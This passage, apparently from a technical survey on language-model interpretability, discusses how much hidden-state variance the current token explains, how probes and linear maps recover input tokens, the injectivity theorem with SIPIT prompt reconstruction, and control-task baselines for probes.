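On new text, the same table scores about −0.05, because each average has a squared error of about $\sigma^2/n_v$. If the current token really accounts for 40% of the variance, the table will show about 43% on the data used to fit it and 37% on new data. The score to report is the one on new documents, with $\bar{h}$ or a linear map used for tokens missing from the table.

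Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, give the same correction for regressions on one-hot vectors, which have a 1 for the current symbol and 0 everywhere else. A linear function of a one-hot vector can assign any value to each symbol, so this regression is equivalent to the per-token table. With a vocabulary of 32 symbols and 262,144 sentences, noise contributes about 0.01% of the residual variance. They also refit with a quarter of the data, which quadruples a spurious score but leaves a real one about the same.

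### Adding position and earlier tokens

In GPT-2 the current token can't account for all of the variance even at $h_0$, which also depends on position. Position is easy to include as a predictor. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split the hidden state at position $t$ of text $c$ into four terms:

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \text{pos}_t + \text{ctx}_c + \text{resid}_{c,t}$$

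The position term is the average state at position $t$ over many texts, minus the overall average $\mu$. The context term is the average state over all positions of one text, also minus $\mu$. The position and context vectors turned out to be nearly orthogonal. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) similarly uses averages over training text to separate position from the rest.

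Earlier tokens are harder to include. A table with an entry for every pair of tokens would need 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000, and most pairs would never occur. The usual compromise is a sum, with a separate table for each distance:

$$\hat{h}_t = b + g_0(x_t) + g_1(x_{t-1}) + g_2(x_{t-2}) + p_t$$

The increase in held-out $R^2$ from adding $g_1$ measures what the previous token contributes beyond the current one. When the two tokens predict each other, as "New" and "York" do, some of the variance they explain overlaps, and we attribute the overlap to whichever token we add first. A sum also can't represent effects specific to a combination of tokens. If the state at "dog" in "hot dog" differs from the sum of what "hot" and "dog" contribute separately, the difference ends up in the remainder.

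The predictors can be chosen functions of the input tokens instead of tables. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) uses this approach to study how models calculate with weekdays and months. It regresses hidden states on such functions and inspects the residuals to see which parts of the representation the functions don't explain.

The model itself can be the predictor. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, ran GPT-2 Small on only the last few tokens of a text and compared the resulting hidden state with the one from the full text. They judged that three tokens generally gave an adequate approximation at every layer. The prediction can depend on any combination of these tokens. The comparison used cosine similarity, which is high in GPT-2 even for unrelated words, so the result doesn't convert directly into explained variance.

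### What the remainder contains

The tokens up to a position determine its hidden state, so the variation that the current token leaves unexplained isn't random. It comes from effects of context that the chosen predictor can't express and, if the predictor is a linear map, from nonlinear effects of the current token. The first position of a text has no earlier context, so the token alone determines the hidden state there at every layer. A sample of very short texts will therefore give a higher $R^2$ than a sample of long ones.

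Cagnetta and Acevedo studied an artificial language in which they could identify the remainder. Each sentence starts as a single symbol, which fixed rules replace with a pair of symbols, then each of those with another pair, until there are 32 tokens. They trained a five-layer transformer on these sentences and regressed its hidden states on all 63 symbols of the tree at once, including those that never appear in the text.

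In layer 1, the current token explains 87% to 100% of the variance at odd positions but at most 7% at even positions, where a pair is complete. At even positions, the hidden symbol that generated the pair explains 89% to 99%, so nearly all of the variance not explained by the current token reflects a summary of the two tokens. Single symbols explain less of the variance in deeper layers. In layer 4, even the best sum of their separate contributions leaves 30% to 50% unexplained at most positions. These shares come from a joint regression, which attributes to each token only what the other symbols don't already imply. The current token would explain somewhat more if it were the only predictor.

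Natural text has no known tree, but we can still identify part of what token embeddings leave unexplained. In the five pretrained models that Cagnetta and Acevedo tested, hidden states in deep layers share a component across all positions of a text, and this component grows with depth. It probably reflects features of the whole text, such as its topic or language. In experiments where a transformer must infer a hidden task from context, *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) finds that the task and the current token together explain most of the variance in hidden states once the context is long. The unexplained part is smaller in later layers, although a score based on the token alone could well fall there.

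The same split works for any grouping of the hidden states. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) groups the states at layer $L-1$ by the next token in the text. Between 79% and 91% of the variance is within groups in every model except GPT-2 XL, where it is 69%. The next token therefore explains only a small part of the state's variance, even though this layer is close to the unembedding. A low share is normal even for a variable that the layer clearly helps to predict.

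### Linear maps from layer 0

The linear maps by Yom Din and colleagues cover more than the jump to the final layer. They fitted one for every pair of layers $l < l'$, choosing the matrix that minimizes

$$\sum_s \|A\, h_{l}^{(s)} - h_{l'}^{(s)}\|^2$$

over a set of sentences $s$, with one random position from each. When $l = 0$, the fit is a token-to-state prediction, although GPT-2's starting vector normally includes position too.

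They fitted the maps for the 48-layer GPT-2 on 9,000 Wikipedia sentences and tested them on 3,000 more. Across the network, the fitted maps had a higher $R^2$ than assuming that the hidden state stays the same. Since each map uses the vector from only one position, part of what the layers do at a position must be predictable from that position's own earlier vector. A related test supports this conclusion. When they replaced different parts of the layers with linear maps, replacing attention reduced the accuracy of the final predictions least, even though attention is the only part that brings in context.

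The scores are probably too low because the sample was small for the size of the maps. The maps fit 1,600 coefficients for each output number from 9,000 examples. For normally distributed inputs, estimating that many coefficients increases the unexplained variance on new text by about 22%, so a relationship with a true $R^2$ of 0.50 would score 0.39.

BERT learns to fill in missing words, and Yom Din and colleagues replaced the token at the chosen position with BERT's mask token before running the model. Every example therefore had the same token embedding at that position, so the layer-0 results for BERT don't measure how well a token's identity predicts hidden states.

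### What "less than 5%" measures

Ethayarajh (2019) reports in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* that in every layer of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, a static embedding explains less than 5% of the variance in a word's hidden states on average. This figure can be very different from the between-token share, so it doesn't show that the current token explains little of the variance in hidden states.

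Ethayarajh takes one word at a time, collects its hidden states from different sentences in a matrix, and computes the share that falls along the first principal component, the single direction that captures most:

$$\text{MEV}_l(w) = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the matrix. Ethayarajh then adjusts for anisotropy, the tendency of hidden states to point in similar directions whatever the word, by computing the same share for a random collection of words and subtracting it. The "less than 5%" figure is the share after this subtraction. Without the subtraction, the average for layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 is around 30%. The adjusted share is negative for many words.

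The formula doesn't show whether the word's average state is subtracted first, but the results suggest it was. In layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2, two random words have an average cosine similarity of about 0.6. If the vectors have similar lengths, one direction must account for at least 60% of their squared length before centering, which is twice the reported 30%. With the average removed, the measure only shows whether the differences between a word's states in different contexts lie along one line. It leaves out the average itself, which is all that a per-token table predicts.

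Suppose the average hidden states of different tokens have a variance of 99, and each token's hidden states vary across contexts with a variance of 1, spread evenly over 100 directions. The first principal component for any one token then explains 1% of its variance across contexts, even though the current token explains 99% of the total variance.

Another of Ethayarajh's measures is closer to $R^2$. Self-similarity is the average cosine between states of the same word in different contexts, $s_{\text{same}}$, and its adjusted version subtracts the average cosine between random words, $s_{\text{rand}}$. If we scale every state to length 1 and weight words by frequency, $s_{\text{same}}$ is the average of $\|\mu_v\|^2$ and $s_{\text{rand}}$ is $\|\bar{h}\|^2$. Their difference is then the between-token variance. The total variance is $1 - \|\bar{h}\|^2$, so

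$$R^2 = \frac{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{rand}}}{1 - s_{\text{rand}}}$$

With similarities of 0.8 and 0.6, the adjusted self-similarity is only 0.2, but the token explains half of the variance.

Adjusted self-similarity falls with depth in all three models. For the middle layers of GPT-2, where $s_{\text{rand}}$ stays near 0.6, this is good evidence that the token's share falls too. In the last layer, $s_{\text{rand}}$ is almost 1, so the adjusted score would be close to zero however much the token explained. For example, a self-similarity of 0.995 and an $s_{\text{rand}}$ of 0.99 would give an adjusted score of only 0.005, but the $R^2$ would again be 0.5. The near-zero score is therefore not enough to support Ethayarajh's description of the last layer's states as almost maximally context-specific.

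Words such as "the", "of" and "to" have some of the lowest self-similarities, although they are hardly ambiguous. Ethayarajh concludes that the variety of contexts a word appears in affects its self-similarity more than its number of meanings does. These words make up a large part of most texts, so they contribute heavily to the within-token variance.

### A lookup table inside a sparse autoencoder

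Dooms and Wilhelm found a practical use for per-token vectors. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a learned list of thousands. Researchers hope that each direction will correspond to a meaningful feature. In a widely used set of SAEs for GPT-2 Small, Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35% to 45% of the features mainly reconstruct common single tokens. They therefore added a table $T$ that supplies the token's part directly:

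$$\hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(h) + b + T(x_t)$$

Here $f(h)$ contains the strengths of the active features. Each entry of $T$ starts as the hidden state that the model produces at the same layer when given only the usual start marker and that token. This state already includes everything the layers do to the token in isolation, which the raw embedding doesn't. Training then adjusts the entries.

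At layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, the SAE with a table reached the same reconstruction quality with about 25% fewer active features. On Pythia 1.4B, Dooms and Wilhelm replaced hidden states with their reconstructions and measured how much the model's loss rose:

| Layer | SAE without table | SAE with table |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.6% | 4.5% |
| 16 | 8.1% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 15.5% | 12.1% |

Both versions were trained on only 70 million tokens, too few for them to finish learning. Still, the table helps even at layer 20 of 24, so the current token has a sizable effect on hidden states deep in the network.

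They also checked directly how close hidden states stay to these single-token vectors by comparing the last-position state of 38,000 prompts with the vector of every token in the vocabulary. The average cosine similarity to the closest vector was very high at every layer of every model tested. Anisotropy alone could explain this, but more than 20% of the time, the closest vector belonged to the prompt's own last token or to one that differed only in capitalization or spaces. This was true even for Gemma 2B, where a random choice from about 256,000 tokens would almost never match.

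The 20% isn't a share of variance, because a state can be closest to its own token's vector and still be far from it. Ethayarajh's 5% doesn't contradict the 20%, because it concerns how one word's states differ across contexts.

### Growing norms and a shrinking share

The embedding is a term in every later hidden state, but it may explain less of them as they grow. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) measures the average length of the residual stream at five layers of three models. From the first of these layers to the last, this length grows by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in Pythia and 8.8 in Llama.

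Some of the growth in the residual stream's length comes simply from adding vectors. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) considers layers that each add an independent random vector of length 1. These vectors are orthogonal on average, so their sum after $L$ layers has an expected squared length of $L$. The growth is faster when layers add vectors that point partly along the stream. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains that the length tends to increase unless the layers systematically add vectors that point partly against the stream.

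In the largest GPT-2, lengths grow by about 4.5% per layer through most of the network. If they did so at all 48 layers, the final state would be $1.045^{48} \approx 8.3$ times as long as the embedding. An unchanged embedding would then make up

$$\frac{1}{8.3^2} \approx 1.5\%$$

of the squared length. This calculation assumes that growth is constant, that no layer cancels any of the embedding, and that everything the layers add is orthogonal to it. To treat the 1.5% as an $R^2$, we also have to assume that the states average zero and that the added vectors don't depend on the current token.

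If the layers left a separate set of directions for the embedding, a linear map could still recover it exactly by ignoring all the others. Even without reserved directions, the embedding could probably be identified. If every embedding is scaled to length 1, the other contributions have a combined length of about 8.2. Assume that they point in a random direction among the model's 1,600 dimensions. The dot product of the hidden state with the right token's embedding is then 1, plus noise with a standard deviation of $8.2/\sqrt{1600} \approx 0.2$. The scores of the other 50,000 tokens are only noise, and the largest would typically be about 0.9, so the right token would usually have the highest score. Trained readouts for recovering input tokens can do better than this simple comparison.

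Cagnetta and Acevedo found a case like this in their artificial language. In layer 3, a linear readout could recover one of the hidden symbols almost perfectly, although the symbol accounted for no more than about 10% of the variance.

Real models depart from the assumptions in both directions. Most of the dilution seems to happen early. In the language models that Krojer and colleagues tested, the cosine similarity between a text token's state and its starting embedding often falls below 0.4 by layer 4. At a cosine of 0.4, 16% of the state's squared length lies along the embedding, whereas growth of 4.5% per layer would leave 70% after four layers.

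Cancellation is also common, but it may not affect the embedding much. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vectors that different layers add. In five of seven model families, vectors from neighboring layers partly cancel, with an average cosine of about −0.2. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern. Vectors from layers farther apart are mostly orthogonal or positively aligned, so deep layers don't generally reverse what much earlier ones added. However, Patrawala and colleagues didn't compare these vectors with the embedding.

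The least realistic assumption is that the layers add nothing that depends on the current token. Feed-forward steps take the token's vector as input and can add new vectors that are just as specific to that token. *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) removes the direction of the input token's embedding from hidden states as a control, and notes that token information can remain in other directions. The per-token average includes all of these effects, so its $R^2$ can be far above 1.5%.

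$R^2$ doesn't depend on scale, so it doesn't fall simply because hidden states grow larger. It falls if only their context-dependent part grows, rises if only their token-dependent part grows, and stays the same if only a vector shared by all states grows.

### Directions and positions that dominate the score

An overall $R^2$ is a weighted average. Let $\lambda_j$ be the variance of the hidden states along their principal direction $j$, and let $R_j^2$ be the share that the prediction explains along that direction. Then

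$$R^2 = \frac{\sum_j \lambda_j R_j^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

Suppose one outlier direction has a variance of 900 and each of 100 other directions has a variance of 1. If the token explains 95% of the variance in the outlier direction and 10% in each of the others, the overall $R^2$ is 0.865.

Whitening removes the weights. It rescales the centered hidden states so that every direction has a variance of 1:

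$$\tilde{h} = \Sigma^{-1/2}(h - \bar{h})$$

$\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. In the example, the whitened $R^2$ is $(0.95 + 100 \times 0.10)/101$, or about 0.11. Neither number alone shows that the token has a large effect on one direction and a small effect on the other hundred.

GPT-2 is nearly as lopsided as this example. According to *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (2021), ten principal components hold up to 97% of the variance in its word representations, with most of it in the first component, especially in layers 3 to 8. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) keeps only the components that cover 98% of the variance and finds that the discarded directions identify the language at the layers where languages share the most structure. A prediction with an $R^2$ of 0.98 could therefore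 fail to distinguish French from German.

Whitening has the opposite weakness, because it gives directions with almost no variance the same weight as the rest, even if they contain only rounding errors. Researchers can limit this by adding a small constant to the variances before inverting them. Yom Din and colleagues instead averaged $R^2$ over the coordinates of the hidden state. This keeps a single outlier coordinate from dominating, but a pattern spread over many correlated coordinates still counts many times.

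The first token of a text can distort the score even more. Cagnetta and Acevedo describe it as one of a few tokens whose hidden states can be ten to a hundred times longer than the others. Take texts of 1,000 tokens in which ordinary states have a variance of 1, the current token explains 30% of it, and the state at the first position is a fixed vector of length 50. The first position then contributes about $2{,}500/1{,}000 = 2.5$ to a total variance of 3.5. The measured $R^2$ depends on what we do with that position:

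| Treatment of the first position | $R^2$ of the per-token average |
|---|---|
| Every text starts with the same special token | 0.80 |
| We leave the first position out | 0.30 |
| Texts start with arbitrary words | 0.09 |

When a sequence begins with a special start token, that token's own entry in the table perfectly predicts the huge vector at the first position. If the sequence begins with an arbitrary word instead, the word's entry is far from that vector because it is an average taken mostly over other positions.

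The first position can also flatten a layer profile. *OrthoRank* (2025) finds that once the first token takes on its special role, its normalized state hardly changes from layer to layer, while the states of other tokens keep changing. A map between layers can therefore score well on the first token without capturing how the other tokens change.

Leaving out the first position doesn't always remove every very long hidden state. In Qwen3-8B, Cagnetta and Acevedo sometimes found a second one in a text, often at a digit. These rare tokens accounted for essentially all of the SAE reconstruction error at layers 6 to 15. Cagnetta and Acevedo excluded every token whose squared length was more than 20 times the layer's median. This removed less than 1% of tokens in each of the five models and changed the scores by less than 0.03 in the models other than Qwen3-8B.

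Their score also divides by the squared length of the hidden states instead of the variance, although researchers commonly call both scores "explained variance". If the average state has a squared length of 9 and the variance around it is 1, always predicting the average gives 0.9 on their uncentered score and 0 on $R^2$.

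## Recovering input tokens from hidden states

Input recovery means identifying an input token from a hidden state. For example, given the hidden state at "is" in "The capital of France is", we try to identify the current token, "is", or an earlier one, such as "France". A token can be identifiable even if it accounts for little of the hidden state's variance.

### Setting up the measurement

The first step is to choose an offset. At offset 0 the target is the token at the hidden state's own position, and at offset −1 it is the previous token. Each combination of layer and offset needs its own predictor.

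That predictor can be a classifier that maps the hidden state to a score for every vocabulary token. It can also map the hidden state into the space of token embeddings and choose the token whose embedding is nearest. Suppose the mapped vector is $(0.9, 0.2)$, and the embeddings of "France" and "Spain" are $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The cosine similarities are 0.98 and 0.76, so the predicted token is "France".

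The tuned lens offers a ready-made version of the second method. An informal suggestion among interpretability researchers was to keep its translators but refit them to recover the input token from each layer. The embedding matrix then takes the place of the unembedding:

$$z = A_l h_l + b_l, \qquad \text{score}_v = \cos(z, e_v)$$

where $e_v$ is the embedding of token $v$. Like the original tuned lens, this version has far fewer parameters to fit than a full classifier. It can also recognize a token that never appeared in its training text, because the model supplies the embedding.

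The last step is to score each layer's predictor on new documents, by accuracy or cross-entropy, and plot the results against depth. Cosine scores should be multiplied by a constant before the softmax. Otherwise even a perfect match among 128,000 tokens would get a probability below 0.0001.

In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) fitted an affine map at each layer of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and text-embedding models, and scored the result against the input embeddings. Token identity was easy to read in the earliest layers and hardest to read around mid-depth. It became partly readable again in later layers, then less so near the end.

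In a decoder-only model, earlier positions have no access to the current token, so attention can't restore the token's identity once its own position has lost it. The partial recovery after the dip must therefore come from the context or from information that was still in the middle layers, in a form that the affine map read poorly.

### Token identity in BERT

The method is older than the tuned lens. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu et al., 2019) ran 408 short texts through BERT and trained a linear map from each layer back to the input vectors. Matching each mapped hidden state to the nearest input vector in the same text recovered 93% of the tokens at the last of BERT's 12 layers. Even without a map, hidden states stayed close to their own input vectors up to layer 4.

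The 93% accuracy isn't comparable with accuracies over a full vocabulary, because it is much easier to search within a text, and these texts had only 58 tokens on average. BERT's input vectors also include position, so a map that recovered only the position could still pick out the right token. Brunner and colleagues doubt that position explains the result, because earlier work found that BERT discards much of the position information after layer 3.

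Each map was also tested on other layers. The map fitted to layer 1 recovered less than 70% of tokens at layers 11 and 12, but the map fitted to layer 12 mostly did better on earlier layers than on its own. How BERT stores token identity therefore changes with depth, although a map fitted to a late layer can still recover tokens from early ones.

To measure how much of each hidden state came from its own token, they used derivatives. The contribution of input $i$ to the hidden state at position $j$ is

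$$c_{i,j} = \frac{\left\| \partial h_{l,j} / \partial x_i \right\|}{\sum_k \left\| \partial h_{l,j} / \partial x_k \right\|}$$

where $x_i$ is the input vector at position $i$. The median contribution of a token to its own hidden state was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% at layer 6 and 10.7% at the last layer. By then, some other token contributed more at 30% of positions. Since the linear map failed on only 7%, it must have identified the right token at many positions where another token contributed more. That is possible because the contribution measures how strongly a hidden state reacts to small changes in each input, not how easy the inputs are to tell apart.

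### Erasure at the ends of words

Many words consist of several tokens that mean little separately. Llama-2-7b splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". To study what happens to such pieces, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear classifiers at every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to predict the tokens at offsets from −3 to 1 relative to a hidden state's position.

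On ordinary text, accuracy for the current and previous tokens fell gradually with depth. At the last token of multi-token words and names, accuracy fell sharply within the early layers. In "Star Wars", for example, the classifiers at "Wars" would soon fail to recover either "Star" or "Wars". Accuracy dropped much less at the first and middle tokens of names. Feucht and colleagues interpret the sharp drop as a sign that the model replaces the pieces with a representation of the whole word or name.

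Feucht and colleagues argue that a shortage of names in the classifiers' training data doesn't explain the pattern in Llama-2-7b, because it should have lowered accuracy at the first and middle tokens too. Test phrases from names were also about as rare in the training text as other test phrases, and removing the few common phrases didn't change the pattern. The small training set is more of a concern for Llama-3-8b, which has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The set contained 428,000 tokens, or little more than three examples per vocabulary token on average.

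They then used the drop in the classifiers' probabilities between layers 1 and 9 to search 500 Wikipedia articles for units that the models treat as single words. The search found about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or names, and about 900 for Llama-3-8b, of which only 5% were. It also missed most of the words and names in the articles, so although the drop is clear on average, it is a poor way to detect individual words.

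*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) supports this timing. It uses interventions to locate where models join word pieces, and finds that most of the joining happens in the early layers of every architecture tested. A linear probe at that depth can also predict whether the joining will succeed. "Erasure" here means that a linear classifier can no longer recover the original tokens from the hidden state. Both results are compatible with the tokens still being encoded there.

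### The injectivity theorem

In the exact sense, the tokens are almost certainly still there, as the theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues implies. For two prompts, $s$ and $s'$, with final hidden states $h_L(s)$ and $h_L(s')$ at their last positions, it guarantees:

$$s \ne s' \;\Rightarrow\; h_L(s) \ne h_L(s') \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

A function with this property is injective. The theorem applies to decoder-only transformers with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. It assumes that all components are real-analytic, meaning a power series describes them near every point. The activation functions tanh and GELU meet this condition, but ReLU doesn't because it has a corner at zero. The initial weights must come from a distribution with a density, such as a normal distribution. Training must consist of a finite number of gradient descent steps, on the full dataset or on batches,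 with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The proof starts with one pair of prompts and treats the squared distance between their hidden states as a function of the model's weights, $\theta$:

$$D(\theta) = \left\| h_L(s;\theta) - h_L(s';\theta) \right\|^2$$

A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, $w_1 - w_2$ is zero along a line in the plane, and a random point drawn from a density has probability 0 of landing on that line. One choice of weights that separates the two prompts is therefore enough to show that the set of weights that makes them collide has no volume. If the prompts differ in the last token, weights that leave its embedding unchanged separate them. If they differ earlier, an attention head can attend almost entirely to the first mismatch and copy it to the last position. Since there are only finitely many pairs of prompts,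 the set of weights that causes any collision also has no volume.

Nikolaou and colleagues show that training preserves this property. A gradient step is locally invertible except on a set of weights with zero volume, so it can't flatten a whole region of possible weights into a set with no volume. After any finite number of steps, the distribution of the weights therefore still has a density, and with probability 1 there are no collisions.

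One can build exceptions by hand, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) extends the result to each layer separately and notes that the part about training does not cover some common practices, including gradient clipping and low-precision updates.

The theorem also assumes real numbers with unlimited precision. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits. Specifying one of 128,000 tokens takes about 17 bits, so 4,000 tokens take almost 68,000. There are more possible prompts of that length than possible hidden states, so some prompts must share a hidden state. This doesn't contradict the theorem, but it leaves open how well real models separate the prompts that people actually write.

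### Looking for collisions

To find out, Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, code and the Pile, and compared the last-token states of all 5 billion pairs. They counted two states as a collision if the distance between them was below $10^{-6}$. They found none in the GPT-2 and Gemma 3 families or in the four models below. The table gives the smallest distance between any two prompts:

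| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

The increase with depth may occur because hidden states get longer as vectors, rather than because later layers separate prompts better. Von Strauss found that the smallest distances in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models stayed roughly stable across layers after correcting for vector length.

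A random sample could easily miss the closest pairs, so Nikolaou and colleagues also took the ten prompts with the most similar states and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. For Gemma 3 1B, this gave about 343 billion pairs, and again there were no collisions.

Rounding the weights to 4 or 8 bits caused no collisions either. Von Strauss rounded the hidden states and found no collisions at 8 bits but a few at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Rounding hidden states can directly make two of them identical, whereas a model with rounded weights can still produce hidden states with many different values.

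### Rebuilding a prompt with SIPIT

Injectivity guarantees that only one prompt could have produced the hidden states, but not that anyone can find it. GPT-2 has about $10^{94}$ possible prompts of 20 tokens. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, avoids searching through them by recovering one token at a time. It needs the model's weights and the hidden states at every position of one layer.

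Since the first hidden state depends only on the first token, SIPIT runs the model on candidate tokens until one reproduces that state. It then fixes that token and tries candidates for the second position, and so on. If the vocabulary is a, b and c and the prompt is "a b", it first finds that "a" matches the first state. It then compares "a a", "a b" and "a c" with the second state. For a prompt of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of size $|V|$, it tests at most

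$$T \cdot |V|$$

candidates, or about a million for 20 tokens of GPT-2.

SIPIT uses gradients to reduce this number further. It replaces the unknown token's embedding with a vector and adjusts that vector to bring the model's hidden state closer to the observed one. After each step, it tests the token whose embedding is nearest to the vector, skipping tokens it has already ruled out.

On GPT-2 Small, this method recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, including some made of random tokens. It took 28 seconds per prompt on average, compared with 3,890 seconds when testing tokens in random order. On versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights, it recovered all 50 prompts of 10 tokens while testing only about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token. Recovery from deep layers took only slightly longer than from early ones.

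SIPIT succeeds even with inexact hidden states if the error at each position is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates. If the closest candidates are 0.1 apart, for example, it can tolerate errors below 0.05.

The last hidden state alone also identifies the prompt in theory, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) had already recovered most of a longer prompt (4,112 tokens) from a middle layer of Llama-3-8B, with a token-matching score of 86.88 out of 100.

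### Recovery by gradient descent

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, study a search that tests tokens less often. They also adjust a vector for each position, but look up the nearest tokens only after the optimization ends. They then test these candidates in order and accept the first that reproduces the observed state, or the nearest one if none does.

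They applied this to the last layer of GPT-2 Small, using prompts of 10 tokens. With 1,000 optimization steps and 2,000 candidates per position, they recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, they recovered 97.5%. They conclude that most of the errors in the first setting were near misses. But 10,000 candidates are a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, so the better result relies partly on nearly exhaustive search. On the same 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered all of them and took 0.65 seconds per token, compared with 30.6 for the more accurate version of their method.

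The slower method's failures are easy to detect, even without the original text. One wrong token changes the input for all later positions, so their hidden states no longer match the given ones. When Słowikowski and Majewski add up this mismatch along the prompt, the total is about ten orders of magnitude larger for failed recoveries than for exact ones.

Most failures involved tokens that begin with a space, most often common ones such as "the", "and" and "of". Their embeddings lie so close to others that a small error in the optimized vector leads to the wrong token. By contrast, when *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) trained classifiers to identify a word's dictionary form, most errors involved rare words. A classifier trains on many examples of common words, while the search needs no training examples.

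### Why search can succeed where a linear readout fails

Suppose a prompt consists of two tokens, $c$ and $x$, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. The first hidden state is $c$, and the second is $(cx, c)$. A linear readout of the second state recovers $x$ no better than chance, because this is the XOR problem again. SIPIT first recovers $c$ from the first state. It then computes the second state for both values of $x$, which gives $(c, c)$ and $(-c, c)$. These are 2 apart, so comparing them with the actual second state always identifies $x$.

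The search has two advantages over a linear readout. It uses the tokens it has already recovered, and it runs the model's own nonlinear computation for every candidate. A linear readout receives only one vector and applies the same matrix in every context. In terms of usable information, the two methods belong to very different classes of predictors.

Across 25 models, Li and Subramani found that linear classifiers generally became less accurate with depth at predicting a word's dictionary form from hidden states. A small neural network did only slightly better at most depths, but it had only 64 hidden units, which is few for distinguishing thousands of words.

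Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that missing information is not why a probe fails. Their theorem supports this for exact information, but the failure can still reveal a real change between layers. Attention and feed-forward steps begin by multiplying a normalized hidden state by matrices, so information that no linear map can extract is also harder for the next layer to use. SIPIT can't show this change because it recovers the prompt from both early and late layers.

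### Recoverable information the model may not use

The injectivity theorem holds for random weights, so even an untrained model's hidden states identify the prompt, though the model can't do anything useful with it. Recovering a token exactly therefore can't show that a trained model relies on the token's identity.

A high linear score doesn't show that the model uses the token's identity either. A layer might store the identity in a coordinate that every later matrix multiplies by zero. A linear readout would then recover the token perfectly, but changing that coordinate would have no effect on the output. Testing whether the model uses the information requires changing it in the hidden state and measuring the effect on the output.

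*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) disables attention heads that copy tokens and measures which tasks the model then does worse. In Llama-2-7b, accuracy at producing synonyms was already low, and disabling these heads did not reduce it further. In Pythia 6.9B, disabling them reduced accuracy at translation, synonyms and antonyms. Whether a task depends on these heads thus varies between models, even though the theorem gives no reason to expect input tokens to be more recoverable from one model's hidden states than from the other's. The experiment tests only one way a model can use token identity, so the Llama result doesn't rule out others.

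Word choice can still affect hidden states in layers where individual tokens are hard to recover. Rizwan and colleagues compared sentences such as "People standing near a table with open pizza boxes" with a paraphrase and with a version that changed "open" to "closed". They checked whether the original's hidden states were closer to those of the paraphrase, which has the same meaning, or to those of the version with nearly the same words. The version with nearly the same words was closer most often in the middle layers, where the researchers' linear map was worst at recovering individual tokens.

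## Baselines that separate the model from the predictor

A fitted predictor's score depends partly on its own parameters and training data, so a high score at layer $l$ may reveal little about that layer. The probe can memorize a label for each word, the current token alone may determine the answer, or the test set may contain near-copies of training examples. Each explanation requires a different check.

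### Control tasks with random labels

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from ELMo's hidden states. A probe that can identify "dog" from a hidden state could memorize that "dog" is a noun. It would then score well even if the layer only preserved the word's identity.

To measure how far a probe can get this way, they introduced control tasks. Every word in the vocabulary gets one random tag out of 45 and keeps it wherever it occurs, so "dog" might be a preposition in both the training and the test text. A probe can learn these tags only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

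$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real tags}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{random tags}}$$

On the first layer of ELMo, three probes with nearly equal accuracy had very different selectivity:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

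The large network scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on real tags and 21.6 points higher on random ones, so its small advantage on real tags could easily come from memorization. Dropout, the most popular way to regularize probes at the time, didn't reliably raise selectivity.

Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that the probe relies on it there.

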